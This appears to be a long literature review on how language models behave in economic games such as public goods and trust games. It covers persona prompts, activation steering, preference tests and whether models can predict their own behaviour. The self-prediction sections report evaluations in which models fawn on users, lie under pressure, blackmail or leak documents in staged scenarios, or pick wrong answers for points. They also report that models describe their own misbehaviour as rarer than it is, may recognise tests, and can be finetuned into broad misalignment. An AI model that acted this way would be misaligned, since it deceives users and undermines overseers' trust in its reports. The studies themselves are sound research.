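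The two persona results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Phelps and Russell's personas describe how a character treats other people's interests, which is what the games test. Han and colleagues' persona describes a general temperament, but their task tests whether the model abandons a moral opinion. The difference is an example of Ajzen and Fishbein's matching principle, applied to instructions rather than attitudes. Phelps and Russell also told the model to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier", which made the persona an instruction about how to play. Han and colleagues measured whether a persona would carry over to a task it didn't mention.

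The instruction to stay in character can't be the only reason personas work in games. Changing one word of the persona, from "generous" to "selfish", halved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's giving, and Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. From the features that consistently differed between the two prompts, they selected 2,048, or 0.024% of all features.

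To test whether these features affect giving or merely accompany it, the researchers copied their values from one condition into the other. Some of the features were relatively more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Setting these to their "selfish" values while the model read the "generous" prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to features tied to quick, associative tasks reduced it by 1.0 point, and doing it to a random selection of the unclassified features reduced it by 0.6 points.

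They also combined the differences into a single direction for each layer of the model and added it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt:

new activity = old activity + α × (generous − selfish direction)

The model gave more with α = 1 and less with α = −1. The same directions, taken only from the dictator game, also worked in other games. In the trust game, the model passed 16.4% of its money without the intervention, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Its answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the intervention was not simply making it prefer larger numbers.

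At least in this model, something that affects giving in one game also affects giving in others, which is one requirement for a disposition. But the features came from telling the model to act generous or selfish, so they may represent the character it is playing. The unmodified model's choices are also strange for a generous player. It gave away nearly half of its money in the dictator game, where it could get nothing back, but passed far less in the trust game, where the other player could return some, and people usually do the reverse. The model may just have learned that dividing a sum with someone means splitting it roughly in half.

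### Three explanations

One explanation for the mismatch between prosocial self-descriptions and selfish play is that alignment training rewards what models say about themselves more than what they choose. Raters see a model's kind description of itself, but rarely see it choose between its own gain and someone else's. This would fit Han and colleagues' results and the gap Andric found between altruism ratings and forced choices. It does not easily explain why aligned models often give more than people do in the dictator game. A choice in a game is also text, so raters' preferences could shape it as easily as a self-description.

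To test this explanation, researchers could run Han and colleagues' questionnaires and Li and Shirado's games on the same base models and their aligned versions. If training raised self-reported kindness much more than sharing, that would support the explanation. If it raised both, the explanation would fail for these games, though it might still hold for acts that take sustained effort. Base models often answer such prompts erratically, so researchers would need to measure the probability of each option instead of using a single reply. An easier test would add Zhang and colleagues' generous direction while the model answers an altruism questionnaire. If the direction changed the model's giving but not its self-description, the two would seem to depend on different parts of the model.

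Li and Shirado prefer the explanation that reasoning training favors payoff maximization. They point out that some of the techniques behind reasoning models came from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Models may have learned to treat every game that way. This history is suggestive, but the experiments don't isolate training as the cause. GPT-4o cooperated less when it had to write out its reasoning, even without new training, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length and kept cooperating. Zhang and colleagues also found that features related to fairness were mostly among those active in multi-step reasoning, so deliberation doesn't inherently lead to selfishness.

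A useful test would compare one model before and after its reasoning training, making it write the same amount of reasoning both times. If the later version cooperated less, the training would be responsible. If the two versions cooperated equally and both became more selfish as they reasoned for longer, the reasoning itself would be responsible, perhaps because it makes models consider the payoffs, as it seems to have done with Qwen3 8B.

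The remaining possibility is that models interpret the game prompt as a request to win. Texts with points, options and an opponent are usually about trying to score highly, and alignment training teaches models to work out what the user wants and do it. Li and Shirado's prompt set no goal, but in one trial GPT-4o supplied its own. Its reasoning steps began with clarifying the objective and ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. If this explanation is right, a selfish move is an attempt to do what the user wants, and is weak evidence of how the model would treat others elsewhere.

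Existing results for GPT-4o from two studies of the public goods game can be used to compare the last two explanations. Players in both studies got back half of what they contributed, but the group gained more from each contribution in Li and Shirado's version.

| GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game | No goal in the prompt | Told to maximize its own points |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 96% (Li and Shirado) | Not tested |
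| Reasons first | 33% (Li and Shirado, 15 steps) | about 20% (Tewolde and colleagues) |

Once GPT-4o reasons, an explicit instruction to maximize its points seems to make only a modest further difference, as one would expect if it had already adopted that goal. The most important condition, the instruction without reasoning, has no data for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o defected there too, the instruction would have the same effect as reasoning, and reasoning might lower cooperation mainly by leading the model to infer a goal. If it kept cooperating, reasoning would be doing something more, such as working out which option earns more points. Gemini 3 Flash defected when given the instruction without reasoning, which is some evidence that GPT-4o would too, but it is a newer model and might have defected even without the instruction.

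Researchers could also get more careful results for the left-hand column by telling a reasoning model that nobody is keeping score, or by replacing the points game with a task that doesn't look like a game, such as two assistants dividing limited computing time between their users. If cooperation recovered, the low rates in the usual games would mostly reflect how models interpret games. If it stayed low, the request to win would be a poor explanation for those rates.

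## Predicting play in social dilemmas from preference tests

A model may contribute little in a public goods game because it cares only about its own points, because it miscalculated, or because it looked no further than the current round. Most of the studies so far record the contribution without determining its cause. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate what a model values from how well it acts on those values. They then ask whether preferences measured with standard economic tests predict how the same model plays.

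In a preference test of this kind, the model makes a series of choices between fixed allocations, and no other player can respond. One item in the standard test of social value orientation offers nine splits, ranging from 50 points for the chooser and 100 for someone else to 85 and 15. Researchers infer how much the model cares about others from the splits it picks, rather than asking it directly.

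### What the model values

Abels and colleagues call their method the Preference-Behavior Model, or PBM. It begins with a *utility function*, a formula that scores each outcome by how much the agent prefers it:

utility = [m × ((1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff) − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome] / 10

The weight m measures how much the two players' payoffs matter, and the altruism weight a is the share of m placed on the partner's payoff. An agent with a = 0 cares only about its own payoff, one with a = 0.5 cares about both equally, and one with a = 1 cares only about the partner's. An agent with a positive q dislikes inequality between the players, and one with a negative q likes it. The weight e applies to an environmental benefit or harm that neither player receives as tokens. Dividing by 10 expresses everything in units of the ten tokens each player gets per round.

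The sizes of m, q and e must add up to 1. Without that rule the data could not determine them, because doubling every weight and making the agent half as careful would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

### How values become choices

A perfect decision maker would always pick the action with the highest value. The PBM allows for five departures from this.

| Term | What it captures |
|---|---|
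| Precision (β) | How closely choices follow the values. At 0, all actions are equally likely. At very high precision, the agent nearly always picks the best one. |
| Discounting (δ) | How much a gain in the next round counts compared with the same gain now, from 0 to 1 |
| Short planning (ω) | The share of decisions in which the agent considers only the current round |
| Repetition (b) | A pull toward the agent's previous action, or away from it if b is negative |
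| Lapses (ε) | The share of decisions that the agent makes at random |

Precision and repetition determine how likely each action is:

p(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action + b if it repeats the previous action)

The PBM calculates this twice, once with values that include later rounds (p_full) and once with values for the current round alone (p_one). It then mixes the two and adds the lapses:

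P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(action) + ω × p_one(action)] + ε / number of actions

Low precision and lapses both make choices less predictable, but an imprecise agent makes small mistakes more often than large ones, while a choice made in a lapse doesn't depend on how much the agent stands to lose.

When a partner responds to what the model does, two equally selfish models can look like a cooperator and a free rider because only one of them plans ahead. Suppose that each contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, and that the partner copies the model's previous contribution. A selfish model loses 0.5 tokens by contributing one now but gains 0.8 when the partner copies it in the next round. It should therefore contribute all ten tokens in every round except the last if it plans ahead, and nothing if it considers only the current round. If it plans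 ahead but values a token in the next round at δ times a token now, contributing is worthwhile only when 0.8 × δ is more than 0.5, so δ must be above 0.625.

### Why preferences and errors must be estimated together

The last round removes the need to plan. Take the same returns, and assume that only the payoffs matter, so m = 1. A contributed token costs the giver 0.5 and brings the partner 0.8, which changes the value of the outcome by

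−0.5 × (1 − a) + 0.8 × a = 1.3a − 0.5

tokens. Giving pays when a is greater than 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38. (The 0.5 is a round number for illustration. The returns in the experiment ran from 0.525 to 0.975.) At a = 0.5, every token adds 0.15, so a precise agent gives all ten. An agent that chooses at random gives five on average, whatever it values.

| Average contribution out of 10 | Altruism 0 | Altruism 0.5 |
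|---|---|---|
| Random choice (β = 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Moderate precision (β = 20) | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Near-perfect choice | 0 | 10 |

We can't infer selfishness from a low contribution alone, or generosity from a contribution of five tokens. Assuming perfect choice would make these inferences less reliable, because a perfect agent gives either nothing or everything unless it is indifferent. Contributions spread between 0 and 10 would therefore push the estimate of altruism toward 0.38, the point of indifference, even if the true value were 0.5.

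Estimating precision as well avoids this error, but it requires data from games with different returns. An agent with altruism of about 0.62 and precision of 10 would make the same choices in this game as one with altruism of 0.5 and precision of 20. If the returns change to 0.9 for the giver and 0.6 for the partner, the first agent gives 7.7 tokens on average and the second gives 8.5.

Economists had already used this approach with people. In *Private costs and public benefits* (2002), Goeree, Holt and Laury gave 32 students 25 tokens each. A token was worth 5 cents if kept, and they separately varied how much a contributed token paid the giver and the others. In pairs where the other person received 6 cents, students contributed 7.7 tokens when they got 2 cents back and 11.7 when they got 4. They estimated that a typical student would give up 10 cents for someone else to gain a dollar.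 A student who was that altruistic and made no errors would have contributed nothing at the lower return, since each token cost 3 cents to give and brought the other person only 6. With errors included, the formula predicts 6.4 tokens, much closer to the 7.7 students gave. *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (1996) likewise attributes people's unexpectedly high contributions to random variation and a few altruists.

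The PBM finds the combinations of weights and errors that make a model's actual choices most probable. For each decision, it multiplies a combination's score by the probability that combination gave to the model's choice. If a combination gave a probability of 0.3 to contributing four tokens, and the model contributed four, the PBM multiplies the score by 0.3. The calculation starts from a mild assumption that agents plan well and choose carefully. It produces a range of plausible combinations, so the estimates of altruism include the uncertainty about errors.

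No amount of behavioral data can identify a model's preferences without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behavior is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable way of turning preferences into actions. A model that always contributes ten tokens could be an altruist that chooses well, or a spiteful agent that always picks the option it likes least. Observing more games would not distinguish them, because both would make the same moves in every game. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, since the two explanations are about equally simple.

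The PBM excludes the spiteful bungler by not allowing negative precision, so choices must lean toward what the agent values. This assumption is sensible for most purposes, whether or not a language model has real motives, but it does not come from the data. The form of the errors is also an assumption, and it can matter. *Estimation of social preferences in generalized dictator games* (Breitmoser, 2013) found that some error models identified types of givers more reliably than others.

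### Three games and fifteen tests

The experiment used three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In each round, both players received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. The prompt included the partner's rule, such as always choosing 5 or copying the model's last choice.

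The public goods game worked like the example above, except that contributions also helped or harmed the environment, depending on the scenario. When they harmed it, concern for the partner and concern for the environment favored opposite choices.

In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players could lose some or all of the tokens they had kept if their joint contribution fell below a threshold, so even a selfish player could have reason to contribute. If five tokens are missing and failure carries a 90% chance of losing everything, a player who keeps all ten tokens expects to lose nine and does better by contributing the five. At a 10% chance, the player expects to lose only one and does better by keeping all ten.

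In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, the number was how much effort a player put into harvesting a shared stock. Each unit of effort earned less as total effort rose, and too much harvesting could make the stock collapse.

Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios for each game, varying the returns, the number of rounds, the starting inequality, the environmental stakes and the partner's rule. Each model played 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once. The repetitions show how consistent a model is, and the variety of scenarios helps separate its motives.

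The models played all of this under 24 persona prompts and in a control condition with no instructions about what to value. The personas combined the four preferences in different ways. For example, one cared only about its own payoff, and another cared equally about its partner's payoff and the environment. Each prompt described the persona's priorities in words. Of the 24 personas, 23 corresponded to definite weights in the utility function, and the other was indifferent to everything.

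The same models, with and without personas, also took 15 preference tests, ten established and five new, with 220 decisions in all. In some tests, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient, and in others it chose between tokens for itself and a benefit to the environment, such as retiring European emission permits. Abels and colleagues applied the same utility function to these answers but kept only the precision and lapse parts of the choice rule, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

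### How the tests and the games disagree

Without a persona, all three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5 in the tests and close to 0 in every game. Their choices in the tests depended on the total number of tokens and hardly at all on who received them, but in the games they chose smaller gains for themselves over large gains for the partner.

Altruism values of 0.5 and 0 predict opposite extremes of contribution. In the public goods game, contributing increased the two players' combined tokens except in some scenarios that paid the players at different rates. Leaving the environment aside, a precise agent with altruism of 0.5 would therefore have contributed everything whenever the rates were equal. One with altruism of 0 would have contributed nothing in the last round.

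The environmental weight was also high in the tests but lower in the games. It was near zero for all three models in the common-pool game, and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both the tests and the games.

To check whether these differences affected play, the researchers used each model's test results to predict its choices in the last round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap was widest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned high payoffs and left their partners with low ones. Poor planning can't explain this, because no later rounds remained to plan for, and neither can random errors, because a player that contributed at random would earn about halfway between the lowest and highest possible payoffs.

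The personas produced much closer agreement. The table compares the weights that the prompts described with the average estimates.

| Weight described in the prompt | Estimate from tests | Estimate from games |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Players' payoffs 1 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Environment 0 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Environment 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 (public goods), 0.99 (collective risk), 0.42 (common pool) |

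Across all the weights, the correlation between instructions and estimates was 0.83 in the tests and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. Finer distinctions were less reliable; for example, prompts that implied weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on the players' payoffs led to nearly identical averages in the games, 0.47 and 0.48.

So these models can follow an instruction to be altruistic or selfish in both the preference tests and the games. Without such an instruction, their behavior differs between the two. This would fit the earlier suggestion that models interpret a game prompt as a request to win, if they don't interpret a plain division of tokens the same way. The amount of reasoning might also have contributed, since reasoning lowered giving in Li and Shirado's experiments. Abels and colleagues set reasoning effort to low for the tests but do not specify a setting for the games.

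### Two kinds of choice

In the preference tests, the models divided tokens, which is closer to playing a dictator game than to answering a questionnaire. They never described their altruism. The gap between their test results and their play in social dilemmas is therefore between two kinds of choice, and it doesn't show that models act differently from what they say.

A model can be generous in one kind of choice and much less so in another, which complicates any study that compares its statements with only one kind. A self-report could match how generously the model divides tokens but overstate its contributions to a public good, or match its contributions but understate its generosity. DeepSeek-V3, for example, shared generously in Li and Shirado's dictator game but hardly ever cooperated in their prisoner's dilemma.

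Preference tests seem to do somewhat better with people. Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, tested a large and varied sample of Danes. How people chose to divide money predicted their behavior in a trust game and a public goods game better than any of 21 other characteristics did. The best predictor can still be modest, as social value orientation was in Thielmann and colleagues' meta-analysis. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, found that people's aversion to inequality predicted overall patterns across four games but was less useful for predicting individuals' behavior.

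The near-zero altruism in the models' games is more unusual. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019), the source of one of the 15 tests, sorted people into types by their choices and found no purely selfish type.

A second study, which shares two authors with the first, also found that a preference test did not predict models' play. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the social value orientation test and had them play the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or end the game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever ends the game takes three quarters of it. Passing helps both players in the long run, but if the other player then ends the game, the one who passed gets fewer points than they would have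 by ending it themselves.

Saponara and colleagues detected no relationship between a model's preference-test score and how long it kept passing in the game. With eight models, they could have detected only a very strong relationship, and three of the eight usually failed a comprehension test about the payoffs. Reversing the order of the options also changed the scores, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

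But when the researchers gave the models real people's test answers and told them to act accordingly, the models' play changed in the expected direction. In one version of the game, the fitted probability of ending the game at the third turn was about 70% with a fairly selfish profile (8 degrees on the test's scale) and 35% with a prosocial one (37 degrees). As in the persona results, imposed preferences predicted play more clearly than the models' own test scores did.

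### From one game to another

A model's choices in one game were more informative about its choices in the other games. Abels and colleagues first checked that the PBM could predict choices in scenarios they had left out when fitting it. Its predictions were better than those of a formula that assumed perfect decisions based on the persona's instructions. They were also better than those of a version that kept the instructed preferences and re-estimated only the errors, so the models were departing from their instructions in consistent ways.

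Next, they fitted the PBM to one game and used it to predict another, changing only the rules. This usually predicted the model's exact choice at least as well as assuming perfect decisions based on the instructions. It did slightly worse only for Qwen when predicting the common-pool game, and for Muse when predicting the public goods game from the common-pool game. For all three models, fitting to the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions of the other two games, perhaps because that dilemma combines a personal cost of contributing with a shared loss to avoid.

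The transferred version also gave much higher probabilities to the choices that models made, but much of this advantage comes from the weakness of the benchmark. In the worked example, an agent with altruism of 0.5 and near-perfect precision (β = 10,000) has almost no chance of giving nine tokens instead of ten. If the model gave nine, the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability, would be 150, compared with 1.6 at β = 20. Almost any formula that allows for mistakes will beat one that doesn't on this measure. The gains in predicting exact choices are better evidence, because wrong predictions there count the same however confident they were.

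Predictions of the resulting payoffs and environmental effects were better than the benchmark whenever the researchers predicted from the collective-risk dilemma, but worse whenever they used the common-pool game to predict the public goods game.

Abels and colleagues also found that, across personas, the weights estimated from one game generally correlated with those from another about as well as the instructions did, and better than the weights estimated from the preference tests did. The tests' correlations were clearly weaker for the environmental weight and the weight on payoffs. For altruism, the preference most relevant to cooperation, the tests did about as well as the other games for Gemma and Qwen, and better for Muse in the public goods game.

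So the tests were good at predicting which personas would be more altruistic than others, but poor at predicting how altruistic an uninstructed model would be. Again, the levels differed widely while the rankings largely agreed. As with Yehudai and colleagues' simulated people, the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the same prompt shaped both sets of choices.

The transfer results also come only from models with personas. In the control condition, the uninstructed model showed low altruism in all three games, which suggests that it is consistent from game to game, but the researchers did not report how well its choices in one game predicted its choices in another. The games also shared features that the tests lacked, including ten-token rounds, a responsive or fixed partner, and a description of the choice as a community matter. These features may account for some of the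 transfer, as one would expect from Ajzen and Fishbein's matching principle.

### Partners, models and missing motives

Disclosing the partner's rule removed a large source of uncertainty. In most real interactions, a model has to guess what others will do. If it expected little cooperation from them, the PBM would count this as selfishness unless it also estimated the model's expectations. Abels and colleagues did not test unknown partners or partners that adapted freely.

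The three models are also mid-sized, with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that more capable models play more deterministically. Random errors might matter less in a stronger model, but a consistent mistake would be harder to distinguish from a preference. Preferences may also change between versions. In one form of Saponara and colleagues' centipede game, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, ended the game from the third turn on.

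Each game was described in only one way, and each persona had only one wording. A different description could have changed the estimated altruism a lot, as changes in layout did for cooperation in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

The utility function also leaves out plausible motives such as returning a favor, keeping to a norm and enjoying the act of giving. Goeree and colleagues tested enjoyment of giving in people and found that it explained contributions less well than concern for what others received, but nobody has shown that this holds for language models. A model that always contributes half because half seems fair would not be weighing payoffs. The PBM would still have to be fit to its choices with some mixture of altruism, dislike of inequality, repetition and imprecision, and the resulting altruism weight might poorly predict what the model does when there is no obvious half to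 give.

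## Models' predictions of their own behavior

The preference tests that Abels and colleagues used compare one kind of choice with another. A self-prediction is the fairest kind of statement to test because the question and the act can match exactly. A researcher describes a situation to a model and asks how often it would cooperate, then puts the model in that situation a hundred times and counts how often it does. Both results are percentages, so they can be compared directly. The match matters for people too, since their answers to hypothetical moral questions diverge more from their conduct when the question gives less context, according to the survey of human studies in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026).

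Asking for a rate also makes sense because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A model that cooperates in 60 of 100 runs has no single move to predict.

A model can predict its own behavior accurately without self-knowledge. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will cooperate more with a partner who copies its moves than with one who always defects. It may know something about itself, or it may only know how players usually behave.

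### Separating self-knowledge from general knowledge

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far of how well models predict their own behavior. One of its evaluations measures sycophancy. After a model correctly answers a multiple-choice exam question, a user insists that a different answer is right. The researchers record how often the model changes its answer in each exam subject. They also ask the model how many times out of 100 it would do so.

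The main score is the correlation across subjects between a model's predicted and measured rates of giving in. It shows whether the model can predict where it gives in more often. Unlike rank agreement, which compares models with one another, this score compares situations for a single model.

Even a perfect predictor can't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain luck. Suppose that a model's true rates average 50% and vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the researcher runs each subject 20 times, chance adds variation of about 11 points. The reliability of the measured rates is then 15² / (15² + 11²), or about 0.65, and the best possible correlation is its square root:

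noise ceiling = √(reliability of the measured rates) ≈ 0.81

With 100 runs per subject, the ceiling rises to about 0.95. Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for every combination of model and evaluation, and dropped combinations with a reliability below 0.5. Without this step, a low correlation could mean either that the model can't predict its own behavior or that the behavior has no stable pattern to predict.

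The *generic-subject control* replaces "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general." If the generic answer predicts the model's behavior equally well, asking about the model itself has added no predictive information. A related check scores other models' predictions about themselves against this model's behavior. If the model's self-predictions reflect information specific to it, they should match its behavior better than the other models' self-predictions do.

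The last control uses no statements at all. It predicts a model's rates from the average measured rates of the other models. This shows how much of the pattern all models share, and therefore how much is left for self-knowledge to explain:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behavior / noise ceiling)²

This share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for breaking company rules under pressure from a customer. A model that predicts its exam results no better than a generic answer does has therefore missed very little, while the same failure on rule-breaking is informative.

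### Nine evaluations, none of them a cooperation game

Besides sycophancy and exam accuracy, the evaluations covered demographic bias in yes-or-no decisions, use of forbidden tools under pressure, and giving answers the model believes are wrong in order to score more points. Two others made the model an airline's customer service agent and measured how often it broke the airline's rules and how often it passed the customer to a human. The last two covered lying under pressure and staged scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. None of the nine is a cooperation game, so these evaluations can show how well models predict their own behavior in general but not how well they predict their own generosity.

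Blandfort and Pawar count twelve models, but they count three of them twice, once with reasoning and once without, so there are nine distinct models. Six are small or mid-sized, and the other three are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
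| The model's own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same measured rates, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The 0.04 correlation is low partly because models often gave the same answer for every situation, which counts as a correlation of zero. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to users 0% of the time in every exam subject. The correlation was higher, at 0.22, when Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to make them act in a certain way. So models can predict to some extent what makes their bad behavior more likely, even when they predict that they would never behave that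 way.

Showing a model the exact items helps, but it helps just as much when the question is about AI agents in general, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The 0.35 for other models' predictions is higher partly because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison scores each model's predictions against its own behavior (a correlation of 0.27) and against each other model's behavior (0.25). If models had much self-knowledge, the first correlation should have been clearly higher than the second.

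A model's predictions fit other models almost as well as they fit the model itself. This would be hard to explain if the predictions drew on self-knowledge, even though a model asked about AI agents in general may imagine itself and so use self-knowledge in its generic answer too. Letting models read records of past behavior gave a similar result. Six models each read their own record and those of the other five, and they predicted their own later behavior no better (0.24) than the others' (0.25).

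The 0.53 in the last row comes from running the tests on other models, which takes far more work than asking a question, so self-predictions shouldn't be expected to beat it. It is more useful for checking whether self-predictions add information beyond what other models' behavior provides. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behavior could explain, predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behavior (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20), mainly because of the bias and sycophancy evaluations. The remaining correlation could reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the items carefully, which any model might do.

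The result is less conclusive for the longer tasks. In the airline evaluations, for example, a model was given only the opening of a conversation that might last dozens of steps. A model could predict its general tendencies correctly and still be wrong about how such a conversation would go.

### The flattering shift

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was a shift in the level of the predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models given the descriptions predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves.

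Over all nine evaluations, predictions from a description were 19 points below the measured rates when models predicted their own behavior and 7 points below when they predicted the behavior of AI agents in general. Epley and Dunning's students showed a similar favorable shift when they predicted their own generosity, and their predictions for their peers were also closer to the truth on average.

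This isn't true of every evaluation. When models were tempted to pick a wrong answer for a higher score, their predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. So when models predict better behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general, that doesn't prove their predictions about themselves are wrong.

Models may be withholding accurate predictions of their own behavior, as people sometimes withhold the truth on questionnaires. Blandfort and Pawar tried a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model sees a list of behaviors and reports only how many it would do, so it never admits to a particular one. The researchers then compare the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior. In the six smaller models, the resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with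 actual behavior. Slang and informal wording sometimes led a model to admit to behavior it had flatly denied, but the answers hardly ever showed where it misbehaved more.

Explaining the test in more detail could make the predictions worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would pick the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to zero once the question spelled out that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. It seems to have answered what it should do instead of what it would do. In a check on the smaller models, 72% of individual answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers to the same question about a generic agent.

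When researchers ask a model how often it would exploit a partner, it may answer "never" because it endorses a rule against exploitation, not because it predicts it would never do so. Asking how often players in general would exploit a partner would show whether the model applies that rule only to itself.

### Larger models

On the four evaluations suitable for comparing models of different sizes, the correlation between self-predictions and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). This doesn't rule out a modest improvement, especially with only three distinct frontier models. The frontier models' predictions with the exact items were also slightly better, at 0.36 against 0.32, but asking about AI agents in general worked just as well.

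Frontier models are also harder to test this way because they misbehave so rarely. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in any of the 24 conditions of the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios. A model that correctly predicts it will never misbehave gets the rate right, but its predictions can't be correlated with its behavior across conditions because neither varies. The models may also have recognized the scenarios as tests, which would make their good behavior weaker evidence of how they act elsewhere.

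Ordinary working habits avoid both problems, since asking a user a question before starting isn't shameful. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared what 14 models reported about 23 working habits with what they did on 86 everyday tasks. For each habit, a model chose the description that best fitted its typical behavior. The choice matched its most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to chance at 34.8%.

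These scores are better than Blandfort and Pawar's results might suggest, but random guessing is easy to beat. Models have many habits in common. In Song and colleagues' comparison, pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical behavior. A model could therefore get many of the answers right by describing a typical AI agent, without knowing anything particular about itself.

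### Training a model to predict itself

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to track its own tendencies, so it might fail to predict them only because it lacks practice. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues *finetuned* models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to predict their own behavior. Each example described a prompt and asked about a property of the response the model would give, such as its second word. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the second did, and they concluded that models have *privileged access*, which is information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

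This is a good control because both models learn from the same record, but they may differ in other ways. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model could predict itself better just because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey discusses evidence that models predict other models better the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself, so it would have an advantage in predicting itself even if it never examined its own workings. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than others, and attributes this to the concepts each has learned, but doesn't think the results demonstrate introspection.

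Later tests give conflicting evidence on whether models have an advantage in predicting their own behavior. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior or the other's. Training improved both models' predictions of themselves, but each could learn to predict the other just as well. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting what it would do next than an explanation by an unrelated model that gave the same answer. This was true in every family of models tested. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that the model had already written out, though the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length, also showed it.

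Even if Binder and colleagues are right, their result may not extend to general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 examples of the same kind. The table compares how well the trained models predicted single responses with how well their self-reports predicted behavior in the evaluations.

| Model | Single responses predicted correctly, before and after | Self-report's correlation with behavior, before and after |
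|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The improvement on single responses is large, since always guessing the most common property would be right about 40% of the time, but the correlations barely changed. A model can learn to predict its next answer without learning its tendencies across many situations, such as a disposition to cooperate.

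### Knowing a trained-in habit

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can describe habits they acquired in training, even if nobody trained them to describe them. For example, a model finetuned on insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, although its training examples contained no such statement.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that models' descriptions of themselves can change as training makes their behavior worse and then better. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 first on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than both the original model and the repaired versions. The models gave these ratings without seeing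 examples of their own behavior.

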